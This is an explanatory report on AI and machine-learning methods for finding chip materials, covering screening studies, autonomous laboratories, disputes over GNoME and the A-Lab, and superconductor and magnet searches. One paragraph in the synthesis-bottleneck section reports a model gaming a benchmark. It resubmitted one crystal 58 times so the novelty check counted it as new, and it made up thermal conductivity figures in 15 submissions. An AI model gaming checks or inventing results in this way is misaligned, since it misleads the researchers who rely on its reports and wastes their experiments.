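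Neural wavefunctions avoid the approximation in E(xc), but they require a lot of computation. For FermiNet, the computation per training step grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of electrons, and the largest molecule it was first used on had 30. Later networks have handled about a hundred electrons, roughly as many as eight silicon atoms contain. Many networks have to be trained from scratch for each new molecule, and if the network is too limited or training stops too soon, the calculated energy is too high. Their most likely use in hardware research is to provide reference values for methods that need less computation.

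### Predicting the Hamiltonian

Interatomic potentials do not predict electrical properties. *Towards a universal model for spin-orbit coupled Wannier Hamiltonians* (Tyner, 2026) uses the example of searching for new interconnect metals. A potential can help judge whether a new metal is practical to manufacture, but it cannot predict the metal's conductance, which depends on its electrons.

The Hamiltonian contains that information. Here it is a table of numbers that describes the energy of an electron in each orbital of each atom and how readily it hops to nearby orbitals. In a chain of identical atoms with one orbital each, where the orbital energy is e and the hopping strength is t, electrons can have any energy from e − 2t to e + 2t. Stronger hopping widens this band and lets electrons move faster. The table for a real material is much larger, but a program can still calculate the bands,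 the band gap and the conductance from it.

Tyner's model takes a crystal structure as input and predicts the whole Hamiltonian in one pass, without the DFT loop. It was trained on 111,905 Hamiltonians covering 69 elements. Such data are scarce, partly because researchers usually delete the large files describing the electrons after a DFT calculation. On 2,000 crystals outside the training set, the model's average error in the band gap was 0.08 electronvolts. Of three networks trained on the same crystals to predict only the gap, the best had an error of 0.09 electronvolts. The main benefit of predicting the Hamiltonian is therefore that other properties can be calculated from it. Both errors are relative to DFT, which tends to underestimate band gaps, so the predicted gaps also tend to be too small.

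Each atom's orbitals interact only with those nearby, so most entries in the table are zero and the computation needed to use it can grow in proportion to the number of atoms. Tyner aims to simulate current through more than 10,000 atoms. The accuracy checks are on much smaller structures, including a twisted double layer of tungsten diselenide with 78 atoms, for which the model needed fine-tuning. The training set leaves out magnetic materials and any crystal with more than 20 atoms in its repeating unit.

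### Simulating a memory cell

Phase-change memory is one of the few devices whose active part researchers have simulated atom by atom. Each cell contains an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium whose electrical resistance is about a thousand times higher when its atoms are disordered than when they form a crystal. A short, strong electrical pulse melts the alloy, which then cools too quickly to crystallise, and the cell stores a 0. A longer, gentler pulse lets the alloy crystallise, and the cell stores a 1. Manufacturers build this memory into some microcontrollers, and researchers use it to compute inside memory. AI chips use other types of memory for their main storage.

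The 2022 potential could simulate a cell of 532,980 atoms melting and cooling over 50 picoseconds. Crystallisation takes tens of nanoseconds, hundreds of times longer. *Full-cycle device-scale simulations of memory materials with a tailored atomic-cluster-expansion potential* (Zhou, Thomas du Toit and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 2022 potential would have needed more than 150 million processor-core hours to simulate just 10 nanoseconds. DFT would be far too slow, since by the N³ rule one step for the whole cell would take about 150 million times as much computation as a step for 1,000 atoms.

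A newly trained potential ran more than 400 times as fast, but with early versions, atoms came too close together, the predicted forces became enormous, and the simulation could no longer track every atom. Adding 906 small random structures to the training data, many of them nothing like the real alloy, fixed this. Leaving them out made the potential slightly more accurate on realistic test structures, but almost every run at 3,000 kelvin failed.

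With the final potential, they simulated the full cycle in a block measuring 20 × 20 × 40 nanometres:

1. A 10-picosecond pulse heated the crystal, and rapid cooling left almost all of it disordered.
2. The block then spent 20 nanoseconds at 600 kelvin. Tens of small crystals appeared within a few nanoseconds, and the final structure had 277 grains averaging 4.6 nanometres across.
3. A second pulse, lasting 40 picoseconds, melted it again.

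Simulating the cycle took about 770,000 core-hours, which would be around 12 hours on 65,536 cores. The second melting needed 0.036 picojoules, compared with 0.064 for the first, because the many-grained crystal melts more easily than the original one. In a separate simulation of a cell for in-memory computing, the crystals formed in different orientations each time, which could help explain why real cells behave inconsistently.

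These energies are theoretical minimums. The program adds heat directly to the atoms, whereas a real device passes a current through them and loses heat to its surroundings. Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi (2025), in *Million-atom simulation of the set process in phase change memories*, show how much such omissions can matter. Their model has 2.8 million atoms but no electrons, which carry some of the heat in a real cell, so they had to choose how heat would escape. About 55 small crystals formed inside the disordered region when they removed heat everywhere at once, 6 when it could escape only through the top, and about 20 in a more realistic arrangement with a hot spot. All three simulations used a layer of atoms held in place to represent the electrodes and insulation.

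### Where the models fail

General potentials are trained mostly on crystals, so they do worse on disordered materials. For the largest ILMlip model, the typical force error on one set of disordered structures is 19% of the spread in the forces. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that their models predict densities for molten alkali chlorides that are 11 to 18% too low. More data of the same kind would not correct some of that error, because the DFT training data leave out a weak long-range attraction between atoms.

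Strongly interacting electrons are a deeper problem, because the reference calculations can be badly wrong. Common functionals describe electrons well when they spread out through a material, but poorly when they are concentrated on particular atoms and repel each other strongly. For example, standard DFT predicts that cobalt oxide is a metal, although it is an insulator. A potential or Hamiltonian model trained on such results reproduces the error. Learned functionals may help. Abdallah and colleagues report that one of these, CIDER26SS, improves on ordinary functionals for several transition metal oxides, even though its training data contain nothing like them.

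Defects affect chips at concentrations far lower than most training sets can represent. Manufacturers may replace one silicon atom in 500,000 to control conductivity, whereas one missing atom in a 20-atom training structure is a defect rate of 5%. Predicted defect energies also have to be very accurate. For one type of misplaced tellurium atom, the energy from Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi's potential differed from the DFT value by 0.28 electronvolts. In a crystal at equilibrium at 600 kelvin, that error would change the expected number of such defects by a factor of about 200. For two other types, the error was around 0.1 electronvolts, which would change the expected number by a factor of 5 to 8.

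Interfaces combine all these difficulties. At the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, the standard insulator in chips, an orderly crystal meets a glass. Their atoms don't line up, and some silicon atoms have a dangling bond, an unused bond that can trap an electron and shift the voltage at which a transistor switches. *Recent advances in the interface structure prediction for heteromaterial systems* shows ten candidate structures for this boundary, some with dangling bonds. Each structure repeats over an area of less than one square nanometre, whereas a real glass doesn't repeat. A realistic model needs many more atoms, which calls for a potential, but it also needs the energies of trapped electrons, which a potential can't provide.

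Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up developing materials for chips, announced a $1 million competition in November 2026 that includes a problem about this interface. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* describes the task as predicting the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide. Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*, which cites the company's challenge website, describes it as predicting the electrical properties of semiconductor interfaces. A correct structure would only be the first step towards predicting those properties.

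Two of the other problems are to find a better way to predict heat flow in solids and to develop a faster, more accurate replacement for today's DFT. Both also correspond to weaknesses of the learned models. The remaining two are to develop theories of how light changes materials and of superconductivity in copper oxides. The superconductivity problem has the largest prize, $400,000, and there is no deadline.

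Before the launch, the company gave the problems to AI agents that were built on leading general models and had internet access and several days for each problem. The agents made little progress, according to Fernholz in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a few days is a short trial for questions physicists have worked on for decades, and a newer model or a larger budget might do better. Advaith Sridhar, a co-founder, told Fernholz that problems in materials science are harder to specify than those in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Sridhar is still more confident than in August that the company will find an industrially useful material within a year.

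## Finding new materials for wires, transistors and memory

There are 82,160 ways to choose three elements out of 80, and each set can combine in many ratios and crystal structures. Nobody can make more than a tiny fraction of these materials, and DFT is too slow to check them all. Researchers therefore search in stages, using quick tests to remove most candidates and slower ones to check the rest.

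### From candidate crystal to measured sample

A full search generates candidate crystals, removes the unstable ones, predicts the property of interest and checks the best results with DFT. Researchers must then make the material and measure it. Zhu, Faizan and colleagues (2026) carried out the computational stages for compounds of phosphorus with metals in *Robust AI-Driven Discovery of Electronic Metal Phosphide Semiconductors*. One such compound, indium phosphide, is already common in optical devices.

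They generated about 76,500 candidate structures by substituting new elements into known crystals, and another 60,500 with MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft. MatterGen works much like an image generator. Its developers added noise to known crystals step by step, swapping elements, shifting atoms and distorting the repeating unit, and trained a neural network to reverse each step. To propose a crystal, the model starts from a random arrangement and removes the noise. A user can steer it towards particular elements or properties. Some of the training data came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties described in EIN Presswire's *Accelerating Discovery*.

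Most candidate materials would turn into something else if anyone made them. The usual measure of this instability is the energy above the convex hull, which compares a compound with the lowest-energy mixture of competing materials that contains the same atoms. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB, releasing 1 electronvolt per atom, and a model proposes A₃B, which would release 0.4. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, releasing 2 electronvolts in total, or 0.5 per atom. A₃B is therefore 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull. On a graph of energy against composition, the hull is the lower boundary formed by straight lines between the stable materials. A compound above it can still last if it changes slowly enough, as diamond does. A compound on the hull is stable only relative to the competitors in the database, so a later discovery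 can leave it above the hull.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether each crystal would hold its shape. Their program shifted the atoms slightly and calculated how they would vibrate. In an unstable structure, some of these small shifts grow, just as a ball balanced on a ridge rolls off when nudged.

A machine-learned potential did the early screening. Before fine-tuning, its average energy error for phosphides was about 620 millielectronvolts per atom, far too large for screening. Fine-tuning it on DFT results for 6,018 structures, chosen to cover unusual atomic surroundings, reduced the error to 25 millielectronvolts per atom.

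| Stage | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Generated | About 137,000 |
| Within 1 millielectronvolt per atom of the hull, by the potential | 10,753 |
| Stable against small shifts, by the potential | 6,067 |
| Still stable in DFT | 4,042 |
| Not already known from experiments | 3,574 |
| Semiconductors with a band gap of up to 3 electronvolts | 196 |

A third of the structures that passed the potential's tests failed in DFT. The search probably also threw out good candidates before they reached DFT, because the potential's average error in the distance from the hull was 34 millielectronvolts per atom, much larger than the 1 millielectronvolt allowed. More encouragingly, 468 of the structures that were stable in DFT matched compounds that chemists had already made.

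The last filters picked out seven new compounds for solar cells and eight for turning heat into electricity. Neither use is in computing. Zhu and colleagues leave synthesizing and measuring the compounds to others.

### Why copper fails in narrow wires

An electron in a large piece of copper travels 39 nanometres on average between collisions, a distance called its mean free path. In a wire narrower than this, it usually first hits the wire's surface or a boundary between two of the metal's small crystals. These extra collisions raise the wire's resistance.

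A metal's resistivity is inversely proportional to the distance between collisions. Multiplying the bulk resistivity ρ₀ by the mean free path λ therefore gives a number that depends only on the metal's electronic structure. If the wire's width d sets the distance between collisions instead, the resistivity is roughly

ρ ≈ ρ₀λ/d

For copper, ρ₀λ is 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ ohm square metres. Dividing this by a width of 10 nanometres gives a resistivity of 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm metres, about four times the bulk value. *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (Maeng and Lee, 2026) reports that the real figure is about ten times the bulk value. Electron collisions at the boundaries between crystals probably account for much of the difference.

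The formula explains why a metal that conducts worse than copper in bulk can make a better narrow wire. Ruthenium's resistivity starts higher than copper's but rises much less as the wire shrinks, because its mean free path is only about 6.7 nanometres.

Copper atoms also drift into the insulation. To stop them, manufacturers line each wire with a barrier and an adhesive layer, but neither can shrink in proportion to the wire. If these layers take up 3 nanometres on each side of a 12-nanometre wire, only half the width is left for copper. A strong current can push atoms along the wire until it breaks. Strongly bonded metals resist both problems, so researchers use cohesive energy, the energy needed to pull a solid apart into single atoms, as a rough guide to reliability.

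### Cobalt and ruthenium compounds

Maeng and Lee searched for cobalt compounds with a low ρ₀λ and a high cohesive energy. Maeng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects*, did the same for ruthenium compounds. Both teams took crystals from the Materials Project and kept metals with at most 20 atoms in the repeating unit. They allowed energies up to 20 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull, because chemists have made many compounds that are slightly unstable according to calculations. The median known compound of this kind lies about 15 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull.

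| | Cobalt | Ruthenium |
|---|---|---|
| Elements per compound | Two | Two to four |
| Compounds considered | 551 | 2,106 |
| Passed the basic filters | 143 | 805 |
| No more than 20% worse than copper on either measure | 13 | 61 |
| Of these, already synthesised | 5 | 14 |

Ruthenium looks like a better starting point than cobalt. Of the two-element compounds that passed the basic filters, 25% of those with ruthenium reached the final list, compared with 9% of those with cobalt. Of the 23 two-element ruthenium compounds on the final list, 17 beat copper on both measures, while only six cobalt compounds do. Most of the cobalt candidates are also magnetic, so they might disturb signals in neighbouring wires. But some of the ruthenium candidates contain technetium or uranium, which are radioactive, so chip makers are unlikely to use them.

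Some of the rankings could change under different assumptions. One compound of molybdenum and ruthenium conducts more than twice as well along one crystal direction as along the others. Its ρ₀λ is slightly better than copper's if current can flow along all directions in parallel, but worse if it has to pass through them one after another. Neither screening models the boundaries between crystals, which contribute much of the resistance in a real wire.

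Experiments support at least two of the candidates. Maeng and Lee cite measurements in which a cobalt–platinum compound had lower resistivity than copper at thicknesses of 10 nanometres or less, and Maeng and colleagues cite promising tests of aluminium–ruthenium. Neither screening used machine learning. A database and a supercomputer running DFT are enough to screen a couple of thousand known structures.

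### Wires that conduct along their surfaces

In a topological semimetal, two electron energy bands meet near the energy of the electrons that carry current. The electron waves around a meeting point have a kind of twist, which comes in whole numbers and so can't fade gradually. Empty space outside the crystal has no such twist, and this mismatch forces conducting states to exist at the surface, often as lines called Fermi arcs. A rough surface can scatter electrons in these states but can't easily remove the states. Thinning the wire increases the share of the current that flows along the surface.

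In *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this effect in many materials. For each material, they used DFT to calculate the Hamiltonian, the table of orbital energies and hopping strengths. They used this table to build virtual wires, typically starting with one 16 repeating units long, 8 wide and 5 high. They then calculated the transmission, T, which counts the channels an electron can take through the wire, each weighted by the electron's chance of getting through. The wire's conductance is proportional to T.

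Next they made the wire narrower, repeated the calculation and fitted a straight line:

T = T_S + W g

W is the width, g is the transmission through the interior per unit of width, and T_S is the surface's contribution. Suppose T is 10 at a width of 8, 8 at a width of 6, and 6 at a width of 4. A line through these points has a slope of 1 and reaches 2 at zero width, so g is 1 and T_S is 2. The surface carries a fifth of the current in the widest wire and a third in the narrowest.

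Repeating this for different surfaces, current directions and electron energies gave about 3,000 values. Copper had very little surface transmission. The new candidates are titanium sulphide (TiS), zirconium diboride (ZrB₂) and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. Their surface transmission is competitive with that of the topological semimetals physicists had already studied for wires.

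Tyner and colleagues tested how roughness affects three of these materials by deleting surface units at random. In the table below, the crossover width, T_S/g, is the width at which the surface and interior of a smooth wire carry equal current.

| Material | Loss of T_S when missing surface units rise from 1% to 5% | Crossover width | ρ₀λ (10⁻¹⁶ ohm square metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiS | 48% | 45 | 37–41 |
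| ZrB₂ | 65% | 10 | 11–12 |
| Molybdenum nitride | 75% | 8 | 2.1–2.8 |

TiS has the most robust surface, but its interior conducts worst, with a ρ₀λ about six times copper's. All three materials have similar values of T_S, so the large crossover width of TiS mostly reflects how little current its interior carries. At equal T_S, the material with the larger g conducts better at every width. On these numbers, molybdenum nitride could well make a better wire than TiS, though mainly as an ordinary good conductor, since Tyner and colleagues accept that its interior would carry most of the current.

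The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where atomic vibrations don't scatter electrons. Earlier work found that vibrations affect topological surface states only weakly, so the ranking may hold at room temperature, but no one has tested that for these wires. Tyner and colleagues found no report that anyone had made TiS in this form, let alone measured its resistance. The evidence for ZrB₂ is stronger, because experiments on thin films have found low resistivity. But in TiS the surfaces that conduct best are also the ones that form most easily, which isn't true of ZrB₂.

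All of these candidates came from databases and physics calculations. Tyner and colleagues then used the results to train a random forest, a machine learning model that averages many decision trees. It predicts a compound's highest T_S from features such as its elements' positions in the periodic table and its crystal symmetry. The model could help choose which compounds in a much larger database to put through the full calculation. They tested it on a random fifth of a small dataset, and close chemical relatives may be in both the training and test data, so its accuracy on unfamiliar compounds is uncertain.

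### Transistors, insulators and memory

Silicon transistors perform worse once the silicon is only a few nanometres thick. Two-dimensional semiconductors, which are naturally just a few atoms thick, could replace silicon, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung are all investing in them. Machine-learning models have little data on these materials to train on. Athapaththu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemiConLens* that one of the most popular databases lists 16,905 two-dimensional compounds but has band-edge energies calculated with an especially accurate method for only 339. Their software fills some of the other gaps in the data from similar compounds, predicts the properties of interest and shows an expert how uncertain each prediction is.

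Better insulators could let manufacturers stack memory directly on top of processors, which would shorten the distance data travels. Today's insulating layers conduct heat too poorly to keep such a stack cool. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, general language models search for replacements. A successful candidate needs a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin, more than ten times that of silicon dioxide. It also needs a dielectric constant below 10, enough stiffness, and a crystal structure that holds its shape. All seven models the company tested found suitable crystals in simulation, more than 500 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run.

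For memory, more than 90 agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 spent three days looking for magnets that produce no overall magnetic field but still sort electrons by spin. Such a material could store data without disturbing neighbouring cells. *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* (2026) describes the two candidates they found. One is a new oxide in which manganese and iron atoms have to alternate like the squares of a chessboard. This pattern breaks down at about 950 kelvin, but such oxides are usually made at 1,170 to 1,570 kelvin, so the standard methods would produce the wrong structure.

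The other candidate, a relative of the pigment Prussian blue, dates from 1999. That sample kept its magnetic order up to 376 kelvin, well above room temperature. But it contained water and had a small leftover magnetic moment, while the agents' calculations assumed a dry, perfect crystal. Two versions of DFT give different estimates of how much the water would weaken the sorting by spin, and no one has measured the effect.

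### The synthesis bottleneck

The manganese–iron oxide shows that a stable crystal isn't necessarily one that someone can make. The hull describes where a reaction could end, but not which starting materials, temperatures and heating times lead there, or whether the ingredients will get stuck as some other compound on the way. Using a material in chips is harder still, because manufacturers usually have to deposit it as a thin film on layers that heat can damage.

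Discovered Materials asked each model to propose a crystal and a recipe for making it, and only one recipe out of more than 500 was plausible enough to try. For the four models with published breakdowns, about 90% of the recipes had critical flaws, most often the lack of a reasonable route to the intended crystal. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria from thin-film specialists, who also reviewed its grades. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test.

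The models also exploited weaknesses in the automated checks. Claude Fable 5 submitted one crystal 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating units, and the novelty check treated these descriptions as new materials. In another run, the model made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row. A laboratory that trusted such a list would waste experiments that each take hours and often cost hundreds of dollars.

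Chemists have had more success when they search close to materials they already know how to make. 中村 (2026), in *新材料の手がかりは、古い記録に*, reports on a team led from Linköping University in Sweden that studies MXenes, a family of layered materials a few atoms thick. The team trained a model on the structural features of MXenes and used it to search old records, where it found 33 compounds that earlier researchers had made without recognising them as MXenes. Guided by these, the chemists made seven multilayer MXenes and then 11 new ones containing rare-earth elements, using a reaction that supplies its own heat and finishes within minutes. The likely uses are in batteries and water treatment.

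### The disputes over GNoME and the A-Lab

Google DeepMind published GNoME in November 2023. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* reports that it predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, 380,000 of them stable. GNoME's neural networks estimated the energies of candidate crystals. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT) and used the results to train the networks for the next round. DeepMind also found that experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

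In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the sampled compounds were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "materials", which in their view implies a use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predictions that other laboratories had confirmed. Those matches are good evidence that GNoME can recognise stable crystals, but weaker evidence that it speeds up discovery, because the laboratories had made those compounds without its help.

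The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested predictions by trying to make the predicted materials. Software chose recipes using models trained on published recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products and revised failed recipes. In a paper published the same day as GNoME's, the team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

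The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify its products. X-rays reflect from the layers of atoms in a crystal, and the angles of the reflections show how far apart the layers are. Two metals with atoms of similar size may either take fixed positions in the crystal (an ordered structure) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). The two structures are hard to tell apart because their strong reflections are almost the same, and only some weak extra reflections distinguish the ordered one.

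DFT searches usually consider only ordered crystals at absolute zero. At furnace temperatures, entropy favors disordered crystals. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, each position contributes k ln 2 of entropy. At 1,200 kelvin, this lowers the free energy by about 72 millielectronvolts per shared position, which can easily outweigh the ordered crystal's lower energy.

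Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds, and in other cases the software had fitted the diffraction pattern badly. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a human expert would analyse the patterns better, but maintained that the laboratory had made most of its targets.

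The criticism of novelty was the stronger side of this argument, but it doesn't change the fact that the robots worked largely unassisted for 17 days. The paper's original title included the phrase "novel materials". *PhaseMatcher* (2026), a paper on a new method for identifying mixtures from diffraction patterns, cites it with "inorganic" in place of "novel".

MatterGen had the same problem. In 2025, its developers reported making a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that the model had proposed, and noted that the two metals were disordered in the real sample. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a compound known since the 1970s and already in MatterGen's training data.

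### Autonomous laboratories since the A-Lab

Several companies now run laboratories of this kind. Ceder is chief science officer of one of them, Radical AI. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company can make and test more than 25 alloys a day. This speed helps with tuning a composition, but it doesn't show how many of the alloys are new or useful.

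Setting up the robots can take longer than running them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes a robot at the laboratory that lets researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand. Planning one experiment can take a scientist and an engineer weeks, so the laboratory has built a language-model agent that turns the scientist's goal into instructions for the robot.

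The clearest results have come from reactions with a known product. OpenAI and the company Molecule.one used GPT-5.4 and an automated laboratory to improve a reaction common in drug research. They ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, 11 gave higher yields than before. The instruments only had to measure how much of an expected molecule was present, whereas a laboratory making a new solid must first identify what it has made.

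Periodic Labs focuses on that problem. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led GNoME, founded the company in 2025 and raised $300 million. Its first laboratory mixes and heats powders, as the A-Lab did. According to Contrary Research, the company wants to train models on its own experiments, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. Its main stated goal is a better superconductor, but McKay also lists heat problems in chips among its early interests in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*.

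In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026) reports that Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. This is progress on the step that undermined the A-Lab's results, though it falls short of producing a new material. Reliable interpretation of diffraction patterns would help every laboratory that makes powders. Periodic had customers in the semiconductor industry by March 2026, but in June Contrary Research still attributed the company's rising valuation to early sales rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

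No chip maker appears to have announced a production chip that contains a material discovered by AI. The newer metals in chip wiring, such as the cobalt Intel introduced with its 10-nanometre process, came from conventional research. Fernholz reports that the start-up Discovered Materials is working with large chip companies but is still looking for its first industrially useful material. Any material it finds would then have to pass a factory's own lengthy tests.

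## Quantum effects and quantum processors

Silicon is a semiconductor because of quantum mechanics, so in a sense every chip relies on quantum effects. Hardware researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for behaviour that has no everyday counterpart and that a device can use. A superconductor carries current with zero resistance below a critical temperature. Some magnetic materials sort electrons by spin, the property that makes each electron a tiny magnet pointing either up or down. Tunnelling wastes power in small transistors, but flash memory uses it to move electrons into its cells. Quantum computers depend on entanglement, which links particles so closely that describing each one separately cannot account for measurements on all of them.

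Finding a new material that shows a known effect is much easier than finding a new effect. Even so, in the century since physicists first saw superconductivity in mercury, new classes of superconductor have mostly been found by accident, as Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*. The main exception is a group of hydrogen-rich compounds that theorists predicted before anyone made them. These superconduct at the highest temperatures on record, but only under extremely high pressure. Recent AI searches have found several new materials with useful quantum effects, all of which physicists already knew.

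### New superconductors

In a conventional superconductor, a passing electron pulls nearby atoms slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts another electron. The resulting pairs move without resistance. Physicists estimate the critical temperature from the strength of this attraction, λ:

T_c = (θ/1.45) × e^(−x), where x = 1.04(1 + λ)/(λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))

Here θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, and μ, often set at 0.13, accounts for the electrons' repulsion. Because λ is in an exponent, small errors in it can change the critical temperature a lot. For the compound YRu₃B₂, Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated a λ of 0.48 with DFT and inferred 0.44 from their measurements. That difference alone changes the critical temperature by about 60%.

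The search that led to YRu₃B₂ started from LaRu₃Si₂, a related compound that superconducts at about 7 kelvin. Its ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners. In an ideal kagome lattice, many electrons have almost the same energy, which leaves more of them available to form pairs. *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2* (2025) screened compounds with the same structure but different elements and found 3,063 within 100 millielectronvolts per atom of the convex hull. Of these, 428 had a predicted critical temperature above 1 kelvin and 58 above 5 kelvin.

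Researchers at Rice University, working with Aalto University in Finland and others, then made two members of the family by melting the pure elements together with an electric arc. Magnetic, thermal and electrical measurements confirmed that both superconduct, but at lower temperatures than predicted. YRu₃B₂ superconducts below 0.81 kelvin, compared with a predicted 3.37, and LuRu₃B₂ below 0.95 kelvin, compared with a predicted 1.88. The screening had excluded LuRu₃B₂ because its calculated vibrations suggested a slightly unstable crystal. The electron energies also varied too widely for the kagome pattern to help superconductivity much.

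Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), a separate group in Gdańsk and Princeton, also made YRu₃B₂. In *YRu3B2*, they report a measured critical temperature of 0.63 kelvin and cite another machine-learning study that had predicted 2.12 kelvin. Chemists had reported the compound's structure long before, and a related compound containing thorium was already known to be a superconductor. So the models correctly identified a promising family but overestimated its members' critical temperatures.

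Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, announced a much broader search in July 2026. Damo calls its Elements Claw system the industry's first AI agent for finding superconductors, according to *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026). The system combines a language model with a specialised model of atoms trained on 125 million structures. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong et al., 2026) explains the method. The agent began with 72,000 recorded materials, predicted which might superconduct, and used GPT-5 to look for measurements in the literature. The search found 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 materials that don't superconduct and 981 without a clear record. The agent then trained a classifier on the confirmed cases and ran it on 2.4 million crystals. The classifier picked out 68,000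 candidates in 28 GPU-hours.

Li and colleagues made four of the agent's suggestions, and all four superconduct. This doesn't establish how many of the 68,000 candidates would superconduct. Few crystals are superconductors, so a classifier that wrongly accepted just 1% of non-superconductors would put about 24,000 false candidates on the list. The four are also similar, all containing rhenium with zirconium or hafnium, and physicists already knew that some zirconium-rhenium alloys superconduct.

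| Compound | How the search reached it | Critical temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | Screening of one crystal family | 0.81 |
| LuRu₃B₂ | Same family, rejected by the screening | 0.95 |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Agent, from a known structural pattern | 6.5 |
| HfZrRe₄ | Agent, newly generated structure | 5.9 |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | Agent, reinterpreted structure | 3.5 |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Agent, overlooked database entry | 2.5 |

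None of these would improve a computer. Superconducting circuits already use niobium, which works up to about 9 kelvin, and removing heat takes more energy at lower temperatures. At 0.81 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator needs about 370 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, five times as much as at 4 kelvin.

### Magnets that sort electrons

Magnetic memory stores a bit in two magnetic layers separated by an insulator thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Electrons keep their spin as they tunnel, so each can cross only if the other layer has an available state with the same spin. Suppose 80% of the relevant states in each layer have one spin and 20% the other. If the layers are magnetized in the same direction, the current is proportional to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they are magnetized in opposite directions, it is proportional to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The circuit reads the bit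 from this difference, which grows as the split between the two spins becomes more uneven.

The two semiconductors that Claude Opus 5.5 agents proposed in October 2026 should sort electrons by spin without producing an overall magnetic field. In the one related to Prussian blue, KV[Cr(CN)₆], the magnetic moments of the vanadium and chromium atoms cancel. But the two metals have different surroundings, so electrons of opposite spin have different energies. This leaves a range of energies next to the band gap, called a spin window, where every available state has the same spin. The window must be wider than the thermal energy at room temperature, about 26 millielectronvolts, or heat will mix the spins. The agents calculated a considerably wider window for their other candidate, the manganese–iron oxide.

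*Luttinger compensated bipolarized magnetic semiconductor* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) had already predicted this kind of magnetism in two cyanides, of manganese and cobalt, so the agents didn't discover it. *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* reports that two semiconductors predicted in 2025 lose their magnetic order below room temperature, unlike KV[Cr(CN)₆]. A 2008 study of magnetism under pressure had recorded the separation of spins in KV[Cr(CN)₆] but didn't pursue it. The agents therefore seem to have recognised a use for an old compound, which is valuable if the prediction holds.

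So far the evidence for both materials is computational. The 1999 sample of KV[Cr(CN)₆] had a leftover moment of 0.125 Bohr magnetons per unit, about 4% of the moment of one chromium atom in the material. *High-Temperature Compensated Ferrimagnetism in the Molecular Framework Cr(pyrazine)3* (2025) reports a laboratory-made magnet, composed of chromium and an organic molecule, whose moments nearly cancel. The next step for KV[Cr(CN)₆] is to make it again and measure the spin window directly.

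### Robots that stack graphene

Magic-angle graphene is two stacked sheets of carbon, each an atom thick, with one rotated about 1.1 degrees relative to the other. The mismatch creates a pattern that repeats every 13 nanometres, about 50 times the repeat distance of graphene itself. Electrons move so slowly in this pattern that their interactions dominate, and physicists discovered in 2018 that the sheets can superconduct at a few kelvin or less. Samples are hard to make because a small error in the angle can ruin them.

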